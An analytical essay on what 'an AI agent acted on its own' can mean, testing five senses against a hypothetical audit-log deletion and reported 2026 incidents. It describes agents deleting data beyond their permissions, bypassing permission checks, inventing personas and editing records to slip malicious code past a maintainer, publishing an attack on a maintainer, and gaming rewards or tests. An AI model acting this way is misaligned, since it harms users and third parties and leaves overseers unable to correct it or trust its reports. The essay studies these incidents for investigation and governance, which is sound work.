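# What it means to say that an AI agent acted on its own

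## Five things "it acted on its own" can mean

An AI agent is a language model that someone connects to software tools and runs in a loop, so that it takes many steps towards a task with little human input. Agents write code, manage files, send email and buy things. In 2026, some also deleted company databases, broke into other organisations' computers and published malicious software. After such events, investigators, companies, courts and journalists ask whether the agent "acted on its own".

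The phrase has no settled meaning, and the technical literature does not supply one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science. All of them include autonomy, but not in the same sense. Franklin and Graesser (1997) say an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". Wooldridge (1999) says agents act autonomously "in order to meet their design objectives", which come from the designer. Shavit and colleagues (2023) require only that nobody specified the behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control.

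### How an agent works

The core of an agent is its model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces from a given input. The developer (here, the company that trains the model) sets the weights in stages. The model first learns to predict large amounts of text. Much of the later training works by reward. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make conduct like the high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer chooses the tasks and the scoring but does not write the resulting habits, which can differ from the ones it wanted. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it hopes to give its Claude models, warns that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to that description.

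While a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but its context, the text it receives as input at a given step, changes. The context usually opens with a system prompt (standing instructions that come with the product) and the user's request. Ordinary code around the model, known as scaffolding, assembles this text and passes the model's output to tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, describes the loop. The model writes a message to a tool, the tool runs, and its output joins the context. The model then runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats, without a human having to read anything in between, until the model produces a message that ends the turn.

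Many models also write a chain of thought, text in which they reason before acting. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) count this text among the most useful evidence about an incident, but they caution that it does not always match the reasoning that produced the action.

An agent's context has a size limit, so the agent can lose instructions. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On the real one the agent began deleting, and it carried on when she told it to stop. The software had apparently lost the instruction to wait while compressing a much larger volume of mail to fit the context, according to SmarterArticles'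 *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Such a loss affects one instance, which is a single run of the model with its own context. Other instances with the same weights can still have the instruction in their contexts.

An agent's principals are the people and organizations whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic names three for Claude: itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. OpenAI has a similar ranking, although it calls operators "developers". In OpenAI's scheme, text from a web page or a tool has no authority unless a principal grants it some. An agent that obeys a command hidden in a web page is therefore following an instruction that no principal gave.

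### What an investigation has to decide

An incident here is a documented event in which an AI agent caused harm or broke a limit that someone had set for it. Investigators have to establish which system or person performed the actions (actor attribution) and why the system performed them (causal explanation). *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), which applies criminology to the agent incidents of 2026, rates the evidence for each separately.

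Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as a vague task, a tool with excessive access or a web page containing hostile text. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a sensible course of action or carry it out. They use the word "cognitive" without assuming a humanlike mind. They expect one incident to involve factors from several groups, because a cognitive error usually has system and contextual causes.

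### The deleted audit logs

Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space. An administrator asks an agent to free some up and goes home. By morning the disk has forty gigabytes free, but the only copy of the audit logs, which record who did what on the company's systems, is gone.

Someone who says the agent acted on its own could be making any of five claims. The story alone isn't enough to determine which are true, so each claim below comes with a version of the story in which that claim is true and the next one is false.

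The weakest claim is that the deletion was *unsupervised*, meaning that no human chose or approved that step when the agent took it. Tom's Hardware uses the word in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. In the "scheduled purge" version, the administrator believes that a backup exists, writes an order to empty the audit folder and schedules it for three in the morning. Nobody watches or confirms the deletion, though it is exactly what the administrator ordered.

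A stronger claim is that the deletion was *uninstructed*, meaning that no principal asked for it as an end or as a means, or that it was *unauthorised*, meaning that it fell outside what the principals permitted. Many harmless steps are uninstructed, and an agent that did only what someone had spelled out would be of little use. OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details while controlling side effects (*Our approach to the Model Spec*) and to use good judgment where instructions run out (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026). In the dropped rule, the company's standing orders forbid touching the audit folder, but the order falls out of a crowded context, as Yue's did, and the agent empties the folder to make room. Its developer had deliberately trained it to remove large files that nobody had opened for months, without asking first, and sold this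 as a feature. The deletion broke the company's rule even though the agent behaved as its developer intended.

Behaviour is *emergent* if it arose from training or interaction without the developer intending it. Suppose that training rewarded speed and left the model with a habit nobody at the developer wanted or noticed: running broad delete commands without checking what they cover. The agent sets out to clear a temporary folder, but its command contains a wildcard that also matches the audit folder. In this stray-command version, the habit is emergent and the loss of the logs is an accident. In a similar real case, a user lost personal folders while using a coding agent, Antigravity. The user's post on Google's AI developer forum, *CRITICAL BUG*, reproduces the agent's apology, which attributed the loss to a syntax error that made Windows read one character in a delete command as the root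 of the drive.

An outcome is *intended by the system* if the system acted in order to bring it about, rather than causing it as a side effect. In the shortcut case, the agent lists the largest folders, finds the audit logs at the top, writes in its chain of thought that removing them would finish the job, and removes them. Rewards for freeing space had made the model willing to delete irreplaceable records to make room, which its developer never wanted. The agent intended to delete the logs, but as a means to the administrator's goal of freeing disk space.

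The most demanding claim is that the deletion served the system's *own goal*, one that guides it across tasks and prompts and does not come from the current instruction. In the cover-up version of the case, the agent deletes the logs because they contain evidence that it broke rules on earlier jobs, and the request to free disk space only gives it an opportunity. In later tests, the same model also removes records of its conduct when the task is to write a report or move a database, and no instruction or training plan explains why.

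| Version | Unsupervised | Uninstructed or unauthorised | Emergent | Intended by the system | Own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled purge | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Dropped rule | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Stray command | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Shortcut | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cover-up | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The claims can't be ranked so that each one includes those below it. In the scheduled purge, the agent deleted the logs on purpose, in whatever sense an agent can, but nothing was wrong with the agent. If a tired administrator clicked "approve" on the command in the cover-up, the deletion would serve the system's own goal under human supervision. If a developer deliberately trained a lasting goal into a model, the goal would be the system's own by the definition above but would not be emergent.

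A simpler scheme would ask only who set the goal and who chose the means, which Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Their participants read stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one story the user orders the hacking, in another the user asks only for money and the system decides to hack, and in the last the system sets the goal as well. The two questions separate the scheduled purge from the shortcut and the shortcut from the cover-up. They do not separate the dropped rule from the shortcut, because those cases differ in what the developer intended. They also leave no clear place for the stray command, because nobody chose the loss of the logs as a means to anything.

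### Why the choice matters

Each version needs a different fix. After the scheduled purge, the company should correct its instructions and keep a second copy of its logs; retraining the model wouldn't help. After the stray command, the company should narrow the agent's permissions and require a trial run before any bulk deletion, and the developer would want to train the habit away. These fixes wouldn't remove the goal that led to the cover-up. A clearer prompt wouldn't change that goal, and a locked folder would block only one way of pursuing it. The company also could no longer rely on what the agent reported about its own work.

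The right fix depends on why the agent acted, as a real case shows. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* describes how a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. According to The Blaze, the agent was doing a routine task when it hit a credential mismatch, and it then found an access token that gave much broader access than PocketOS knew. Asked afterwards for a reason, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only "staging", the copy that programmers use for testing. If that answer is right, the agent was confused and had too much access, and restricting its access would be most of the fix. But the answer is weak evidence, because the model composed it after the event in reply to a question, and a system concealing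 its real reason could have given the same answer.

Investigators can also blame the model for a fault that lies elsewhere. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) lists several ways in which an agent with a well-meaning operator does harm: the agent misreads its goal or pursues it too hard, the operator specifies or configures the task badly, or content in the environment redirects the agent. These can look alike from outside. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which a memory shared by several agents was poisoned with false material. The poisoning was mistaken for misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims or uses means that its principals do not want. A team that made this mistake could retrain a sound model and leave the false material in the memory.

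Official categories also sometimes group these cases together. OpenAI's 2025 document has an example close to the audit logs, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI filed it under "misaligned goals", a heading that covered misalignment, misunderstanding of the task and deception by a third party. Mistakes in carrying out a task the assistant had understood went under "execution errors", and harm from simply obeying had its own heading. The remedies for misaligned goals were to follow the chain of command, reason about the user's intent and ask questions when in doubt. These suit a misunderstanding but would do little about the cover-up, in which the agent understood the request. OpenAI has since revised the document, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists a new taxonomy of risks among the changes.

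### What "precise" requires

A precise reading of "it acted on its own" needs a definition that classifies clear cases correctly. The five versions of the audit-log story can test such a definition, because their facts are stipulated, including what the system was trying to achieve. A definition of "own goal" fails if it puts the shortcut in the same class as the cover-up.

Two investigators with the same file should also reach the same answer, which is hard to achieve even with simpler labels. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. The paper treats this as tolerable in an archive, where people can use different schemes to answer different questions, but as a source of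 friction in law, where a definition fixes obligations. California's SB 53, for instance, makes some uses of "deceptive techniques" by a model against its developer reportable before any harm has occurred, so a disagreement about whether a model deceived anyone can become a disagreement about whether the company broke the law by not reporting it. Lemieux and Abouzeid went some way towards a shared standard in their study. Both coded every incident independently before settling their differences, and besides "authorized" and "unauthorized" they used a third label, "unspecified", for actions the principal had said nothing about.

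Finally, investigators must be able to test the claim with evidence they can get. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need logs of the model's inputs and outputs, documentation of the system and its training, and records of what each tool did. Much of this is private, and some is kept only briefly; in 2025, Anthropic's default was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days. An approval record can show whether a human confirmed a command, but no log of a single night's work could show that a goal guides a system across tasks.

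The 2026 record is also stronger on who acted than on why. Lemieux and Abouzeid grouped their 18 incidents into 16 rows and rated the evidence on who acted "high" in 13 of them. They rated the evidence on why "high" in only one, which covers academic pricing experiments. Anthropic changed its diagnosis of its own incidents within weeks, but the attribution stayed the same. In the row closest to the audit logs, an Anthropic employee's agent started sub-agents that bypassed permission checks, and one of these deleted other jobs, "likely unintentionally". Lemieux and Abouzeid rated the evidence in that row medium on who acted and low on why.

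## Acting without instruction or permission

An investigator can often tell whether a step was unsupervised, uninstructed or unauthorised without knowing why the agent took it. These words describe how the step relates to the agent's principals, so most of the evidence is in logs of what the agent did and records of what people told it and allowed it to do.

A step counts as supervised if a human chose or approved it when the agent took it, but supervision comes in degrees. An administrator can confirm every command, approve a plan of thirty commands at once, or watch the agent work, ready to stop it. An alarm that goes off after a step may limit the damage, but it doesn't make that step supervised. Someone who clicks "approve" forty times an hour without reading is formally approving each step but not really supervising the agent.

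Principals often give an agent a goal and leave the means open. For example, a principal might tell an agent to free up some disk space without telling it to empty the temporary folder. In the shortcut version of the audit-log case, the administrator instructed the agent to do the job, but the agent chose deletion as the means without being instructed to.

Most uninstructed steps are still authorised because they fall within what the principals permit. For example, an agent that is fixing a bug may open files nobody mentioned. A step can also be instructed but unauthorised, as when a customer asks a shop's agent for a refund that the shop's rules forbid. For this reason, Lemieux and Abouzeid record whose rule the agent departed from in every incident they code. The rule may come from the user, the developer, a safety constraint, or a third party whose systems the agent touched, and these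 rules can conflict. Technical access doesn't show that a step was authorised, so an agent that has the password to a database may still lack permission to use it.

### What an instruction leaves open

No instruction lists every step, and people also rely on limits they never state. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug, for example, doesn't usually add that it must not impersonate anyone. After an incident, investigators therefore often find that people had neither requested nor forbidden what the agent did. They need a standard for what the principal implicitly asked for or ruled out.

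The law of agency, which governs agents who act for other people (their principals), has such a standard in the Restatements, summaries of American common law that courts often follow. According to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent has actual authority for an act if the agent "reasonably believes", based on what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wishes it. Wishes the principal kept private don't count, nor does anything that came to light later.

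"Believes" is an awkward word for software, so an investigator can instead ask what a competent person with the same context would have concluded. This test works well unless the context itself is faulty. In the version of the audit-log case where the rule was dropped from the agent's context, a person who saw only the remaining text might reasonably have gone ahead, even though the company had stated its wishes clearly. Whether the agent acted without permission then depends on whether the software that trimmed the text is part of the agent or part of the channel the company used to instruct it.

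Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, use a broader standard. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) call behaviour "unsanctioned" if the model autonomously acts in ways that "violate norms or human intentions". They avoid "misaligned" because it suggests that the model's values differ from people's, and their observations often allow other explanations. For each of their 11 test settings, they wrote a concrete description of what would count as unsanctioned, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. Other language models then judged the transcripts against those descriptions. The verdicts are repeatable only because people decided in advance what would count, and there is no such description to consult after a real incident.

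The same study found that a model's instructions can considerably affect how often it does things it was not instructed to do. The team varied 12 features of the settings across 23 models and collected over 600,000 samples. Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal in its prompt, telling it to act independently or to consult humans, and explicitly discouraging conduct that humans would not approve of. The results show what raises or lowers the rate of unsanctioned behaviour but not how common it is, because the first versions of the tests typically produced none and the team had to modify them until some appeared.

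### A frolic of his own

Courts faced a similar problem long before software. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian in London, and the master argued that the cart should not have been there. Baron Parke told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had made a detour against the master's implied commands while on his business, but not if the servant had gone on "a frolic of his own". So a worker can disobey and still be acting within what lawyers now call the scope of employment.

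Later formulations say more about what takes a worker outside that scope. Employer-Employee Law's *Section 23 Restatement (Second) of Agency* (2008) summarises the 1958 Restatement as requiring that the conduct be the kind of work the employee was hired for, fall substantially within the authorised time and place, and come at least partly from a motive to do the employer's work. Section 7.07 of the third Restatement excludes acts within an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. In *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc*, a 2012 case about an employee's careless driving on an out-of-town assignment, Arizona's Supreme Court focused more on outward facts, asking whether the conduct furthered the employer's purposes and whether the employer controlled it or had the right to. The employee's purpose can still decide a case.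 In one that reached the Maine Supreme Judicial Court, the lower court had cleared the employer because the worker's conduct was "not actuated by a purpose to serve" it, and had added that both Restatements led to the same result.

The difference between a detour and a frolic applies quite well to AI agents, and it separates cases that an investigator would group together by asking only whether an act was unauthorised. In the shortcut version, the agent destroyed the audit logs to finish the administrator's job, so the deletion was a detour, though an unwelcome one. In the cover-up version, the job only gave the agent an opportunity to delete the logs, so the deletion looks much more like a frolic.

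Other parts of the test fit AI agents badly. Much of the case law is about where an employee's work ends and private life begins. An agent has no private life, and somebody starts every run, so time and place do little to separate its principals' business from anything else. A general-purpose agent also has no job description, so "the kind of work" rules out very little. The test then depends mostly on purpose, which is the hardest part to establish. The doctrine also applies only by analogy, since American agency law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The purpose of the doctrine is to decide who pays, which the later section on liability covers.

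### The AISI evaluation

In late July 2026, agents in a routine AISI test of hacking ability acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models worked on two simulated networks in 122 runs, with tasks such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of its 35.

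Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented people to press a volunteer maintainer for approval and, when someone challenged the code in public, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

These steps were unsupervised. Nobody was watching the runs live, and general network monitoring raised the alarm. The steps were also uninstructed, in that AISI set the goal but never told an agent to deceive anyone.

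It is harder to say whether the actions were unauthorised. AISI had given the agents permission to use the internet so that they could download tools. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes, citing AISI's technical report, that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do there. AISI explained that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training. Any limit from AISI was therefore implied. Under the reasonable-person standard there was such a limit, because someone hired to attack a practice network, and given web access for tools, would not conclude that the client wanted a stranger deceived. GitHub, the site that hosts the project, did have express rules, and it confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service.

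Two facts weaken this verdict. First, the technical report, in a passage that Willison quotes, calls it "uncertain" how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, and a model that took everything it met for part of the exercise would have had less reason to see a limit. Second, AISI had misconfigured some prompts, so in a number of runs the agent wrongly believed that no solution existed within the intended scope. That comes close to an instruction to go outside the scope. But in other runs agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. The total of 19 covers both kinds of run, and "unauthorised" is a safer description of these other runs than of the misconfigured ones.

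### METR's catalogue

In *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps "clearly against the user's intention". It began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

METR (2026) scores each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, such as by circumventing safeguards or using resources it was not meant to use. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to users or choosing an approach because it was less likely to be detected. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight was needed to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of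 the task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and at the highest tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down.

Within a tier, a Claude model assigns the exact score. The overreach score reflects how hard the same feat would have been for a human, and the deception score reflects how hard the conduct would have been to discover reliably. The scores therefore measure skill as well as disobedience, so if two agents break the same rule, the one that does it more cleverly scores higher.

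METR's category is narrower than "unauthorised" because it also requires the agent to have acted "knowingly". In the stray-command version of the audit-log case, the agent went well beyond what the administrator wanted, but by accident, so the case would fall outside the overreach scale. Applying the category therefore requires a judgment about what the agent had registered, often with little evidence, because, as METR acknowledges, the public material on many incidents is very limited.

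Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs. The list can't be used to estimate how often agents overreach. Eighteen incidents come from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting from a much larger number of cheating attempts. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Developers that publish more will appear more often. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the list is better evidence about ordinary work than a collection of staged scenarios would be.

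### The matplotlib post

In early 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent's blog then carried an attack on him of about 1,100 words. Shambaugh did not know at first who ran the agent. Its operator later came forward anonymously in a statement, which The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces.

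The operator had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. If that is true, the post was unsupervised, but only because the operator had chosen in advance not to supervise the agent. The attack would also have been uninstructed, although the operator had asked for some kind of response.

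It is much less clear what the operator had permitted. The agent's character came from a file called SOUL.md, which included the instruction "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The file's one rule, written in coarse language, was not to be obnoxious or leak private information, and it ended "Everything else is fair game." A personal attack arguably broke the rule against being obnoxious, but it could equally be seen as the combativeness that the rest of the file encouraged.

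The file also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator could not tell when the line about standing down had appeared. If the agent added that line, the agent wrote part of what looks like the operator's instruction, and did so with the operator's general permission. Without a history of the file, it is unclear whether the agent's action meets the definition of "uninstructed".

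Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat session. To support the first figure, he cites 59 hours of continuous activity and research and writing too fast for a person. This is strong evidence against a human author. It is weaker evidence that the operator didn't send one short message during those 59 hours, because the only available activity logs cover the agent's public actions on GitHub. Shambaugh's evidence against such a message is mainly the operator's statement, along with some comments by the agent that corrective guidance came only afterwards.

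### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity drew worldwide attention. Investigators of a single agent can hope that its operator comes forward, but roughly 17,000 human accounts operated the agents on Moltbook. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out from timing alone which agents had a human behind their posts.

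The method relies on OpenClaw, the software most of the agents ran, which wakes an agent on a schedule (every four hours or more on Moltbook). The agent then decides whether to post. A person can also prompt it at any time. Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between each agent's posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores zero. Gaps of one hour, one hour and ten hours also average four hours but score above 1. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

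The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only 9,838 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum the method requires. The method classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. Li also traced six viral themes to the first account that posted each. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. The religion, the promotion of cryptocurrency and the talk of consciousness all started with accounts that posted irregularly. The phrase "my human" came from the platform's suggestions for posts.

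Li had no set of posts of known origin, so had to check the method indirectly. A security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours, and every agent then needed new credentials. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which Li interprets as human-operated agents coming back first. Elsewhere, Li reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and explains this by scheduled agents resuming before the humans did. These two explanations conflict. Timing also did not match the other signs of human involvement that Li looked for in the content of posts and in the owners' accounts.

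Li also treats the fading of the viral themes after the restart as evidence of human effort. Hostility to humans fell the most, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But the phrase "my human", which the platform suggested, fell almost fourfold, more than talk of consciousness did, so a decline alone doesn't show that a human was the author. The origins of the themes are better evidence, and they weaken the claim that agents came up with all of them unprompted.

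Even a perfect version of the method would test only one meaning of "on its own". Regular timing suggests that no human prompted the post when it went up, which is close to "unsupervised". *When Agents Talk* (2026), another study of the same network, considers instructions instead. It concludes that the agents are "not fully autonomous" because people write the files that set their beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent whose file tells it to post advertisements every four hours would be autonomous by Li's measure, even though it was following instructions.

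### Is it only obedience?

Some writers conclude more generally from cases like these that agents that "go rogue" are merely obeying a badly stated goal. Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience*, compares such an agent to a satnav that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and plots a route through a park. On this view, the agent does what people told or allowed it to do, and the fault lies in vague goals, excessive access and poor monitoring. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what AISI saw "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants wishes too literally. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks talk of rogue AI risks hiding the human decisions that made the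 incident possible.

Good evidence supports much of this. AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its task, and nothing in its account requires the agent to have had a goal of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues found that explicit discouragement had effects, which is also consistent with this view, since a system indifferent to instructions would not respond to them.

The difficulty is the "or" in Trent's phrase about what the agent was told or allowed to do. An agent can pursue exactly the goal it was given by means that its principal forbade, obeying one instruction while breaking another. Trent's own examples include agents that overrode interruptions and restrictions to finish a task, which they were able but not permitted to do. In the same Scientific American article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that the agents repeatedly chose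 routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. Lemieux and Abouzeid call this pattern "innovation", the sociologist Robert Merton's term for when people keep an approved goal but substitute their own means. *Joel v Morison* had already covered this in the case of a servant who disobeys while on his master's business.

To show that an agent knowingly broke a limit, an investigator has to establish that the limit existed, that the agent's context contained or clearly implied it, and that the agent recognized it and went ahead. In the AISI case, the evidence for the first point is weak because the limit was unwritten. The evidence for the last is stronger, because the agent edited its record to look harmless, which suggests it recognized that someone would object. This is not conclusive, since a model that believed the maintainer was a character in an exercise might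 have edited the record as part of the exercise. The section on intention discusses what counts as knowledge in such a system.

The obedience argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that such an agent had its own agenda, but it doesn't show that the agent stayed within its permissions.

### How statutes describe it

Legislators have had to choose between these readings because reporting duties depend on them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. One route to such harm, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is a model engaging in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The conduct must also be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault,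 extortion or theft if a human did it.

This "unsupervised" reading doesn't depend on what anyone asked the agent to do. An attack would qualify if a criminal ordered it and then left the agent running, but not if the agent attacked without being told to while a human meaningfully supervised it. The reading suits a law about dangerous capabilities but is a poor test of whether an agent departed from its instructions. It also depends on what counts as "meaningful" supervision. An administrator who approves commands unread presumably doesn't provide it, but the phrase doesn't specify how much attention would be enough.

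A 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act bill, before the State Senate, took a different reading. It listed as a possible safety incident a model's "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". This is close to "uninstructed", and is just as unclear unless someone specifies how far a request extends. Taken literally, it covers most of what an agent does between the request and the result. It also covers an agent that follows the operator's standing instructions, since the operator is not the user. The bill required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which would have excluded trivial cases, but developers would still have had to decide whether a user who asks for a goal has also requested the steps taken to reach it.

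New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) drops the phrase, replacing the original article with one that uses California's wording on human oversight. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new text lists a model's "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a separate route to catastrophic risk. That is closer in meaning to "unauthorised", though an agent can exceed its permissions without escaping anyone's control.

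The AISI incident would probably not have been reportable under the new text. It caused no deaths, injuries or large losses. The act makes some deception reportable before any harm occurs, but only if the model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This agent tried to deceive a volunteer who maintained someone else's software.

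## Emergent behaviour and what the developers intended

Whether an agent's behaviour is emergent depends on what its developer intended, not on whether it broke a customer's rule. An agent can break such a rule while doing exactly what its developer trained it to do, as in the dropped-rule version of the audit-log story. People also use "emergent" in other senses, and a behaviour can be emergent in one sense but not in another.

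### Weak emergence

The most exact sense of "emergent" comes from philosophy. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines weak emergence for systems of many small parts that change according to a fixed rule. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if simulating the system step by step is the only way to derive that state from the rule and the outside conditions (including the starting arrangement).

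Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as a square of four living cells, which never changes. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino spreads and throws off debris, and the only known way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it, which shows that it stops growing after 1,103 steps.

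Bedau stresses that even an unlimited calculator would have to go through the steps, so the need for them doesn't come from human ignorance. Everything that happens still follows from the rule, so there is no mystery in it. Bedau contrasts this kind of emergence with strong emergence, in which a whole has causal powers that its parts can't account for, and finds that idea "uncomfortably like magic".

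A language model's behaviour is probably weakly emergent in this sense. The rule is the arithmetic that turns a context into the next piece of text, and nobody has a general shortcut for predicting from the weights what an agent will do forty steps later. But this is equally true when an agent processes a refund correctly and when it deletes a database. Bedau thinks weak emergence is rampant in all complex systems, so the concept is useful to science but doesn't help an investigator work out what was unusual about a particular run.

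### Four looser uses

In writing about AI, "emergent" behaviour usually means behaviour that is unforeseen (nobody predicted it), unintended (the developer didn't want it), untrained (no example or reward taught it directly) or inexplicable (nobody can say why the system did it).

Developers can foresee a behaviour without intending it. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the team that built the agent model ROME, which is affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, warns that brittle tests and incomplete checks can reward flawed work, so that an agent learns to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses instead of solving the task. The team built a four-stage filter to keep such cases out of its training data. If ROME had learned to cheat anyway, its developers would have foreseen the cheating but not intended it.

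Training can also directly reward behaviour that the developer doesn't want. Suppose a coding agent learns to end a program before any test runs, so that no test can fail, and the scoring program gives the agent full marks. The developer didn't intend this cheating, even though training produced it and the reward explains it.

### Wanted, specified and rewarded

"The developer didn't intend it" is ambiguous because a developer's intentions pass through several stages before they affect a model. Suppose a developer wants an agent that frees disk space without losing anything people need. The developer specifies a score equal to the gigabytes freed minus a penalty for each protected file deleted. But the training program's list of protected files is incomplete, so the agent loses no points for deleting protected records that are missing from it. The developer's goal, the score it specified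 and the behaviour that training rewarded therefore all differ.

In specification gaming, a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, as the coding agent did by skipping the tests. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when every score is correct. Suppose every large, old file in training was rubbish. An agent that deletes what nobody needs and an agent that deletes whatever is large and old would have earned identical rewards. The difference would appear only on a server where the large, old files are audit logs, which the second agent would delete. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent like the second as one that remains competent but "optimizes an unintended objective".

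An investigator who hears that a behaviour was unintended should therefore ask at which stage. The scoring rules show what the developer specified, and training logs may show which runs earned a reward. The developer's wishes are harder to document and also the easiest to assert after an incident. A developer that knew its scores rewarded the deletion of unlisted records, and released the agent anyway, could truthfully say that it never wanted the logs deleted, but calling the deletion "emergent" would understate the developer's responsibility.

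### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect now called emergent misalignment.

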